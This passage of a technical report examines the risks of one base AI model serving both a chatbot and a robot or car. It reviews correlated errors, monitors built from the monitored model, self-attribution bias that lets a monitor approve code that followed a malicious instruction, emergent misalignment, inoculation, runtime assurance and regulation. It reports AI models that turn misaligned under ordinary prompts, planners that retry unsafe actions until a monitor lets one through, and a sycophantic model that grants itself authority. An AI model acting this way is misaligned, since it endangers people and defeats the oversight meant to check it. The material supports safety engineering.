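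Errors can also spread through the web. Willison recorded that, soon afterwards, xAI found its newer model, Grok 4, responding badly when users asked for its surname. The model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompt in response. A planner that searches the web could pick up another product's failure in the same way.

### How often different models make the same mistake

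Updates are a risk because they change the model, but errors shared between products are a risk even without an update. If two products misread the same scene in the same way, neither can be used to check the other.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

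After adjusting for accuracy and other features, a shared developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. A shared architecture added about 8 points on the second, the only leaderboard with architecture data. The effect can be much larger for closely related models. A Llama model that handles images and a related text-only Llama model chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This pair is probably the study's closest equivalent to a chat model and a robot model with a shared base.

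Different company names are weak evidence that two models are independent. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, so better models may make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

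Other studies measured the correlation between models' errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 commercial and open models on exam questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true or false, and used two kinds of simple classifier to read the judgments from the models' internal activity. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates.

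| Study and task | Closer relation | Correlation | More distant relation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | Same family | 0.53 | Different families | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Same family | 0.40 | Different families | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first classifier | Same family | 0.36 | Different families | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second classifier | Same family | 0.42 | Different families | 0.35 |
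| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Same model, asked twice | 0.91 | Different models | 0.59 |

In the first four rows, belonging to the same family modestly raised the correlation between models. The numerical-estimate study found no clear family effect, but it did find that asking the same model twice was much less informative than asking two different models, which is the most relevant comparison for a shared service.

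Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails on the same problem. When Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 competition mathematics problems, every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%.

Voting among models does not remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models acting as judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

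Combining models that produce text in different ways reduces errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well 38 models' answers compressed together, assuming that answers produced in similar ways share more structure. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for low similarity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

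All of these results come from text answers, mostly to exam-style questions. None of the studies tested robots or cars, which might share more errors because they often have similar cameras and training scenes, or fewer because their controllers differ.

### The common-cause calculation

Reliability engineers call this problem common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts that were meant to back each other up. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause from the coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes all the parts to that cause. They list use of the same software as one coupling factor.

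The most widely used model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, describes the coupling with one number, β. This is the fraction of a part's failures that have a common cause and therefore disable the other part too. If each of two channels fails with probability p on a given decision, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The probability that both channels fail is therefore about 0.0001, compared with 0.000001 if they were independent.

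| β | Probability that both fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 2 times |
| 1 | 0.001 | none |

Even a small β removes most of the benefit of a second channel. A third channel barely helps, because in this model a common cause disables all of them. At β = 0.1, the common-cause term stays at 0.0001 however many channels the designer adds.

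A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, gives β values of 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that act on their signals. Rausand and Lundteigen note that critics find the checklist's scores somewhat arbitrary. The standard's ranges were not estimates for neural networks that share an origin, and β could plausibly be higher for those networks.

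### A monitor built from the model it monitors

Suppose a robot's planner and a monitor both read the scene before the robot moves. Each misreads it once in 1,000 decisions, and the robot does something dangerous only if both are wrong. Over a million decisions, independent models would produce about one dangerous action. If the developer built the monitor from the planner's model and β were 0.1, there would be about 100. If the monitor made exactly the same mistakes as the planner, there would be 1,000, the same as with no monitor.

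The 0.1 is illustrative. No published study appears to have measured β for a planner and a monitor that share weights. β would also depend on the type of failure, since two models might share most of their mistakes about partly hidden objects but few of their mistakes about speed.

Gorbett and colleagues use a related formula that works directly with the correlation ρ between two models' errors:

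P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With the first classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If these correlations also held for models that are each wrong only once in 1,000 times, which is a large assumption, the probability of both being wrong would be about 0.00036 for a same-family pair and 0.00026 for a different-family pair. A monitor from another family would then reduce joint failures by just over a quarter, but they would still be 260 times as common as if the models failed independently.

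On the actual test, where errors were much more common, using different families hardly helped. With the first classifier, both models in a same-family pair accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With the second, pairs from different families did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%). Individual error rates explained about half of the joint errors, so choosing a less accurate monitor for the sake of diversity can lead to more joint errors.

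A model used as a monitor can also judge an action too leniently because the action appears to be its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions in programming and computer-use tasks. The action appeared either earlier in the conversation as the model's own output or in a new conversation as material from a user. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction.

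The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself. Telling a model that it had produced the action had little effect, which suggests that the structure of the conversation matters more than being told who produced the action. Starting the monitor in a new conversation is therefore an easy way to reduce the bias, although it does not address mistakes that come from the shared weights. The experiments involved text and software tools, so the size of the effect on a robot is unknown.

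Developers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If a planner and a monitor each accept both "the lane is clear" and "the lane is blocked", they share at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues checked models with such pairs of opposite claims and, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers. The check misses every case in which both models accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, and those cases may be the most dangerous.

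A planner and its monitor can share sensors, timing and remote services as well as model weights. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that a shared failure in sensing or timing can defeat both the check on a command and the fallback plan. For example, a muddy camera would mislead two unrelated models that both rely on it. If the planner and monitor both run on one remote service, an outage stops them together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends keeping safety-critical protection on the machine itself so that it still works when remote services fail.

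### Repeated errors behind a high average

A model's average score does not show whether its errors are scattered or repeated. *Humanity's First Exam* contains 544 questions in 136 groups of four similar ones, on tasks such as counting mugs in a picture or naming the colors of letters in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average chance of getting all four questions in a group right four times each was 85.8%.

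GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single attempts, and its chance of getting at least one right answer in four attempts was only 97.9%, so it missed nearly all the same questions every time. For the next four models, four attempts would not have fixed roughly 60 to 70% of errors. A machine that repeatedly asked such a model about an image it had gotten wrong would mostly get the same wrong answer.

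Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models. The largest groups were mistakes about position, direction or path (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). These figures are approximate because a language model assigned the causes, though a second model produced a similar visual share of 72%. More reasoning did little to improve vision. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from low to high lifted its main score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. These results are a concern for machines that steer by camera, and they weaken the case for making a monitor safer by giving it more time to think.

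Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one group of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The models gave only 11 wrong answers across the other three versions. A monitor from another company would probably have missed that error too.

But when one of the 12 best models made an error in a group of four slightly different versions of a picture, it usually failed on only one of them. If the same holds for camera images, a monitor that uses a camera at another angle could catch errors that a second company's model would miss when given the same image as the first model.

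The test exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Many of the images were also AI-generated, and people answered only 90.8% of a sample of the questions correctly. The repeated and shared errors are therefore better evidence of what kind of mistake to expect than of how often a robot would make it.

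Updates can change how many errors two models share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write and test software, argues that developers should measure independence again whenever a model changes. Suppose an update to the planner and monitor in the earlier calculation leaves each with a failure rate of 0.001 but raises β from 0.1 to 0.5. Each would pass its own tests as before, but dangerous actions would be five times as common.

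## Ways to limit carry-over while keeping one base model

A company can keep one base model and limit what passes from the chatbot to the machine by separating the two models in training, testing the machine after each update, and checking its actions while it runs. Researchers have measured many of these safeguards, mostly in text and sometimes on robots, but none of the robots ran a model first tuned for engagement.

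### Separate post-training and separate adapters

The most direct safeguard is for the control team to start from the base model as it was before any chat post-training and do its own post-training. Rewards for jokes or flattery then never change the control model's weights. The team has to build instruction-following and refusals itself, and flaws from pretraining remain. Part of the chatbot's persona can still carry over if the team trains on text the chatbot wrote, because subliminal learning is strongest between models with the same starting weights.

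Two fully trained models are expensive. Li and colleagues note that fully fine-tuning a VLA, which typically has 7 billion parameters or more, costs too much for most deployments. LoRA adapters are a cheaper way to branch. Both products share the frozen weights W, and each has its own adapter:

W_chat = W + B_chat A_chat

W_control = W + B_control A_control

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32, meaning its two matrices are 32 numbers wide, holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

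Switching an adapter off restores the original model exactly. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues point out in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026) that this lets a developer compare a model in training with its original using little extra memory. It also means that a robot's chat adapter cannot affect the machine while only the control adapter is loaded.

This works only if W is the base model. If W already contains the chat post-training, the persona is in the part that both products share. The software also has to load the right adapter, and loading the wrong one would resemble the xAI fault that brought back Grok's old instructions. Even a small adapter can still be harmful. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible, caused emergent misalignment in a model of 0.5 billion parameters when applied to only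 a few layers.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Sometimes the control model has to be built from the chat model, perhaps because the robot needs the chatbot's skill at conversation. The consumer team can then try to stop unwanted traits from spreading. One method is inoculation prompting, in which the team asks the model for the unwanted trait during training and drops the request afterwards.

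In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model learned to use capitals but answered in English once the instruction was removed.

Their explanation is that training changes a model more when an answer surprises it. The training loss for an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. If a model would produce a Spanish answer 1% of the time, the loss is 4.6. If the instruction raises that to 90%, the loss is 0.1, and there is little left to learn about Spanish. (These probabilities are illustrative.)

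Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to sycophancy. They trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which the user proposed a correct solution and the model praised it. The model learned to agree with wrong solutions too. Telling it during training to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced this sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task. But the method was sensitive to wording, and changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit. The developer also has to know the unwanted trait in advance, which is difficult when the side effects of humor training are unknown.

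The suppressed trait can also come back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. They inoculated it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, even when the test used the unusual format. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models still never gave that name, but others gave it up to 90% of the time.

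A second experiment inoculated GPT-4.1 against the effects of insecure code. The inoculated model was especially often misaligned under a system prompt that closely resembles the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. The same prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1. A company's inoculated chat model could therefore pass the usual tests and still become misaligned when the company adds an ordinary persona prompt.

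A variant called stratified inoculation reduces this problem. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside the 5% of training examples that showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeated these clean examples to make up a quarter of the training and paired them with varied, ordinary prompts. Only the remaining examples got the inoculation prompt. In all six setups, including one on sycophancy, the unwanted trait appeared less often than with plain inoculation. Mistaking a contaminated example for a clean one did much more harm than the reverse, so a small, carefully checked clean set is better than a large one that may contain contaminated examples.

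### Other defenses during fine-tuning

Kaczér and colleagues compared inoculation with several alternatives. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions. One defense is the KL penalty, which keeps the model's answers close to the original model's. Another adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that fitting the data doesn't require changing the weights in that direction.

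The last defense mixes in 5% ordinary, helpful conversations. The researchers could choose these at random or select the ones to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the original model did. They removed refusals from the selected set because too many made the model incoherent.

The table shows misaligned answers averaged over the four datasets, and whether each defense let a model learn two harmless tasks. One task was arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped. The other was school mathematics, on which a smaller Qwen model was trained by reinforcement learning.

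| Defense | Misaligned answers | Swapped-symbol arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| "Evil" direction | 0.8% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| Random helpful examples | 2.2% | 28.5% | 91.3% |
| Selected helpful examples | 1.0% | 36.1% | not reported |

The KL penalty almost eliminated misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning a new meaning for the plus sign. Turning a chat model into a robot controller requires a far larger change in its output, so the penalty probably belongs in the consumer team's training and not in action training. With the "evil" direction, the model did worse under reinforcement learning than with no training at all (66.3%). Inoculation did little in this 7-billion-parameter model, though it worked well in one with 32 billion. The first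 two columns come from single runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing helpful examples into the training data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. When they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for a Python template, a model trained with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on helpful examples afterward worked better. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples gave misaligned answers to the template questions only 0.41% of the time.

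### A safe character and safety data from the machine's own tasks

A control team that starts from the base model has no chat persona to suppress, but the model still needs a default character. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to train a safe one. A large model wrote a profile of an honest, kind and competent person and answered about 600 personality and values questions in that character. It then turned the questions into everyday situations, such as a first visit to a neighbor's home. The researchers added 240 refusals of harmful requests and fine-tuned smaller models on the combined data.

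They compared this with ordinary safety training on the same amount of text. In the hardest test, they forced each answer to begin with a cheerful agreement to help. The table shows how often the models went on to give a harmful answer, averaged over three sets of requests.

| Starting model | No added training | Ordinary safety training | Safe character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, base | 75.9% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
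| Llama3.1-8B, base | 70.4% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 59.6% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 22.5% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

The safe character helped base models a great deal, but it made one instruction-tuned model worse and barely changed the other. The method therefore suits a company that branches from the base model better than one that retrains its chatbot. All these results come from text answers, and it is unknown whether the character would persist through action training.

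Safety data also has to come from the domain where the model needs to behave safely. In the context-confusion experiments, large amounts of general safety data did not reliably help, but about 50 examples from the affected domain restored normal behavior on privacy questions. Chen and colleagues' robot results fit this, since a physical arm completed almost no hazardous tasks after training on refusals recorded as robot movements.

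Those refusals all began at the start of a task. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks already under way. In simulation, they let an ordinary robot model begin a prohibited task and then handed control to a model trained not to do it, much as Pang and colleagues forced the opening of an answer. Some models that never turned on a stove from the starting position did so every time they took over halfway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

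Their remedy trains the robot to hold still and keep its grip unchanged at every stage of the prohibited task, while it practices its permitted tasks as before. After a takeover, the original model finished the prohibited task 99.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% for a model trained on refusals like those of Chen and colleagues and 1.3% for a model given the new training. With the new training, the robot also had no recorded drops or other incidents. Success on permitted tasks fell by one to two percentage points in the two task sets where the researchers reported it.

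Each of these models learned to avoid one known task, and the researchers used only tasks in which holding still was safe. A car on a motorway has no single action that is always safe, so its developers would need a different safe response for each situation.

### A regression test for every consumer update

Training can leave a trait that appears only after certain cues, so the company also has to test the trained model. A regression test, which checks whether an update has made something worse, would run the old and new control models through the same scenes, with the same starting positions and random seeds, and compare how often each reaches the point just before harm. The company would repeat the test for every consumer update that reaches the control model, including edits to shared prompts.

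The choice of test requests matters as much as their number. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 20% of GPT-4o's training data consisted of poisonous fish recipes and the rest of harmless recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Tests of a robot that shares its base model with a humorous chat app should therefore include jokes, dares, role-play and the app's formatting, as well as plain commands.

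Developers can't try every cue on a robot, so they need a way to choose which ones to test. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that brought back a suppressed trait more strongly also produced internal activity closer to that under the inoculation prompt. A company could rank thousands of prompts by this similarity and test the closest ones on a robot, although nobody appears to have tried this method on one.

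The 3/n limit on the failure rate comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For example, a robot that fails once in 1,000 trials still has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Chen and colleagues ran the physical arm at two steps per second, with a limit of 400 steps (200 seconds) for most tasks and 1,000 steps for long ones. The last column of the table assumes one robot arm running continuously at 200 seconds per trial.

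| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time on one arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 5.6 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.9 years |

After refusal training, the arm had no failures in 100 trials with the mannequin, but that is still compatible with a failure rate of 3%. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000, and a single failure would raise it to about 1 in 630.

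A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the new model's failure rate but doesn't show that the update made no difference. The company would need about 23,500 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Testing both versions on the same scenes can reduce this number, because only the scenes where their outcomes differ affect the comparison. Most of the trials would have to run in simulation, with a smaller set on hardware to check that the simulator is realistic.

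The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Repeating one scene 3,000 times provides evidence about only that scene. If a team keeps adjusting a model until it passes a fixed set of scenes, the limit no longer holds, and the team needs new scenes for the final test.

### A verified controller that can take over

Runtime assurance surrounds a complex controller with simpler software that engineers can verify, so it doesn't depend on predicting which prompt will cause trouble. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a design called Simplex for vehicles and robots that use foundation models. A monitor watches the complex controller, and a verified safe controller takes over if the monitor detects danger. According to *ADMITBench* (2026), a version called Black-Box Simplex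 also works when the complex controller's internals are unavailable, as they usually are for a licensed model.

The switching rule is

- carry out the proposed action if the safe controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards;
- otherwise, hand control to the safe controller now.

For example, a car might be moving at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead. Its safe controller can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks a new proposal every 0.1 seconds. If the complex controller proposes to hold its speed, the car will travel 3 metres before the next check and could then stop in 56.25 metres. The total is 59.25 metres, so the monitor allows the proposal. If the complex controller proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the total is 60.01 metres, and the safe controller brakes instead. The monitor uses only speed, distance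 and acceleration, so it applies the same check even if a passenger has teased the planner that made the proposal.

This makes runtime assurance well suited to a model that changes often. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved when the safety guarantee survives replacement of the model that proposes actions. At each step, the monitor must decide which actions are safe before it sees the proposal, and the model must have no other way to reach the motors. Then

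P(violation) ≤ Σ αₜ + η

Here αₜ is the chance that the set of permitted actions at step t contains an unsafe one, and η is the remaining risk in the design of the safe controller. The formula doesn't include the proposing model, so the limit holds even if a company replaces that model while the machine is running. However, the errors add up, and with an α of one in a million and ten decisions per second, the sum reaches 3.6% after an hour.

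Wan and colleagues also show why the monitor should do more than judge each proposal as it arrives. Suppose it accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, and the planner tries again after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After 50 proposals it is 92%. Language models often retry, and a persona trained to be persistent might retry more often.

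The main limit of runtime assurance is that it can enforce only what the monitor can measure. It works for distance, speed and force, but poorly for hazards that depend on meaning, such as handing someone a knife instead of a toy, because the movement is nearly the same for either object. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that even in driving, existing filters mostly cover collisions, the drivable area and single maneuvers, and leave out wider goals such as avoiding restricted areas.

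A second result from Wan and colleagues makes this limit exact. It applies when two situations look identical to the monitor but an action is safe in only one of them. For example, a robot might have to pour from one of two identical bottles, one holding water and the other bleach. If the monitor allows the robot to pour the water 90% of the time, it must also allow the bleach at least 90% of the time. Better software can't fix this without better information, such as from a label or a chemical sensor.

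Some systems do check meaning. *GARV* (2026) describes two of them. Safety Chip turns prohibitions into logical rules and blocks actions that break them, while RoboGuard checks a robot's proposed commands against safety rules and a map of the objects around it. The rules can be exact, but some component still has to recognize the objects they cover, such as a knife. If that component is another copy of the shared model, common-cause failure is possible again.

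### Whether safety belongs in the model or at the point of action

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training a model to refuse is the wrong way to make its actions safe. When a chatbot writes something harmful, the harm is in the text, so a model can learn to recognize it. When a model acts, they argue, the harm depends on whether the action exceeds what the user authorized:

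auth(a) ⊆ A

A command to delete an account looks the same whether or not the user allowed it. Since the model's input usually doesn't include the permissions the user granted, Li and Zhao conclude that no training can teach the model to respect them. They want separate software to hold the list of permissions and check every action against it.

Li and Zhao's evidence comes from software agents. In one case, a model trained to resist malicious instructions deleted a user's account in 78% of attacks that described the deletion as a test, while the same model without this training refused. Similar training made agents fail at the first step of 47 to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% before it. From such results they draw two testable claims, that safety training can make a model less safe and that training alone can teach a model only the surface signs of a dangerous action.

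Refusal training made the robot arm tested by Chen and colleagues much safer without lowering its average success on safe tasks, which contradicts the broadest reading of the argument. One likely reason is that the hazards were visible. A robot that sees a baby and a dangerous object has most of the information it needs, and the user's permission wouldn't make handing over the object safe.

The second claim has better support, since most of the failures that remained in simulation involved safe and unsafe tasks that looked alike. The wallet task in the same experiments is also less clear-cut than the baby task, because an owner may want to throw out an old wallet. Refusal training cut the arm's rate of throwing away valuables from 41% to zero, but a robot that always refuses has learned a rule about wallets rather than about what the owner allowed.

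Training and permission lists therefore suit different hazards. Training can deal with dangers visible in the scene, which a permission list would miss if the user asked for the action, while a permission list can deal with questions of authority that camera images can't answer. Li and Zhao suggest removing safety training once external checks are in place. On present evidence, that would be a mistake for robots, because no external check recognizes visible hazards reliably enough to replace the training.

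External permissions would be especially useful against a playful planner. Most of the errors that researchers found in commercial robots were goals the planner had added, such as an unrequested dance. If the user has authorized only conversation, a permission check would block the dance, whatever persona the model was using. The check would have to come after the software that translates text into commands, because that software caused some of the unwanted movements by itself.

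Someone still has to decide what A contains, which Li and Zhao list as an open problem for open-ended tasks. A carmaker can write a short list of what passengers may change, which might include the destination but not the following distance. A household robot gets vaguer requests, and asking for permission each time would make it tiresome to use. If the company lets the chat model infer what the user has authorized, a sycophantic model could grant itself more authority.

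## Separate models or one shared model

A company with good monitors and permission checks must still decide how much its chatbot and its machines should share. Safety standards, EU law and US defense policy all affect that decision. None of them appears to deal specifically with a safety-critical model that also serves a consumer product, but their general rules still apply, and a shared model makes some of those rules hard to meet.

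### What vehicle safety standards require

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics and software in production cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that a carmaker rates each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Functions that need no ASIL, such as playing music, get the label QM, for quality management.

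When functions with different ratings share a computer, the standard requires freedom from interference, which means that a failure in a less critical function must not cause a more critical one to fail. If the music player crashes, the brakes must still work. Texas Instruments' *Implementing Mixed Criticality* describes chips with features for this purpose. Engineers must also examine the design for ways a QM part could make a safety-rated part fail. Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference* calls this analysis resource-intensive.

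A cabin chatbot could interfere with driving software by taking its processor time, overwriting its memory or sending it bad data. The definition in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which Haworth (2017) quotes in *A question about ISO26262*, concerns one element of a system failing and causing another element of the same system to fail. Behaviour that carries over through training fits this definition poorly, because nothing in the car has failed if a company trains its chatbot to be agreeable and the driving model becomes agreeable too.

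The coexistence rules in ISO's *Road vehicles -- Functional safety* (2018), the ninth part of ISO 26262, are a bigger obstacle to sharing a model. If one element contains functions with different safety ratings, all of it must meet the highest rating unless the company can show that the less critical functions won't interfere with the others. Engineers can put ordinary programs in separate areas of memory, but the same weights in a neural network may help produce both a joke and a steering decision. A carmaker that used one network for both would therefore have to develop all of it, including its humor training, to the standard required for steering.

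The same part of ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between independent components, so a verified braking controller could carry most of the requirement and the language model much less. But a monitor built from the model it checks would be hard to defend as independent.

ISO 26262 mainly concerns faults. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers risks from limits in a system's perception, decisions or specification, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes. A planner that speeds up because a passenger complains would fall under ISO 21448, since no part of it has broken. Neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). In *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions predicted a new edition in 2027, with adaptations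 for machine learning.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. Because AI systems vary so much and change so quickly, the carmaker argues from evidence that its particular system is safe, rather than meeting detailed product requirements. A clause on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment suggests that a carmaker shouldn't treat a new version of a language model as a routine update. UL Solutions notes that the scope includes AI outside the vehicle that can affect the vehicle's safety. A chat model on a remote server would be covered if it directed the car.

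*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a 2025 paper, points out a gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes the carmaker has already turned its overall safety goal into measurable targets for the AI component. Setting such targets is fairly easy for a network that finds stop signs. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of a network that must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. A comparable target for a persona might limit how much more often a planner proposes a forbidden action when a passenger teases it or pleads with it.

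Hawkins's example also involves shared weights. To save money, the developers start from a network used in an autonomous truck, which they justify by the similarity of the two vehicles' driving scenes. A chat model would be hard to justify this way. The developers also remove German road signs from the data because the vehicle will drive in Britain. A carmaker that licenses a finished chat model can't remove unsuitable conversations from its training data, but it would still need evidence to be confident that the system has no unintended functions or properties, a requirement that Hawkins lists from ISO/PAS 8800. An inherited persona is arguably an unintended property.

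ISO/PAS 8800 offers limited guidance on a model's character. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) found only a few short sections in it on value alignment, which means making a system behave in line with human values and people's intent for it. One of the suggested methods is reward modeling, which is usually done by the company that trains the language model, not by the carmaker. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the headings "Transfer learning" and "Alignment of intention" appear in an annex that contains information, not requirements.

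UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, also relies on a project-specific argument, called a safety case, which the company writes. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use and environment. According to GlobalSpec, the standard's scope includes the effects of inaccurate or biased training data, so it could cover a control model trained on what chat users like. The company would also have to reassess its safety case if the model changed.

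### How the EU AI Act divides responsibility

The EU AI Act divides duties between the company that provides a general-purpose model and the company that builds a high-risk system with it. The provider must document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks. These duties have applied since August 2025. The builder of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records, provide for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

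The Act may not require a model's provider to tell a robot maker what the model is designed to optimize for, which is the detail that matters most for carry-over. The Act's annexes require this information only in the documentation for regulators. The documentation for companies that build on the model must cover items such as its architecture, its input formats and the origin of its training data. A robot maker could receive all of this without learning that the provider had rewarded the model for keeping users engaged.

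The Act partly addresses this by requiring the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. A robot maker that gives an ordinary chatbot a high-risk task becomes the provider of the resulting system. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses. A company that makes both products, as Google does, can have both sets of duties.

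Fine-tuning rarely makes a robot maker the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than most robot training requires.

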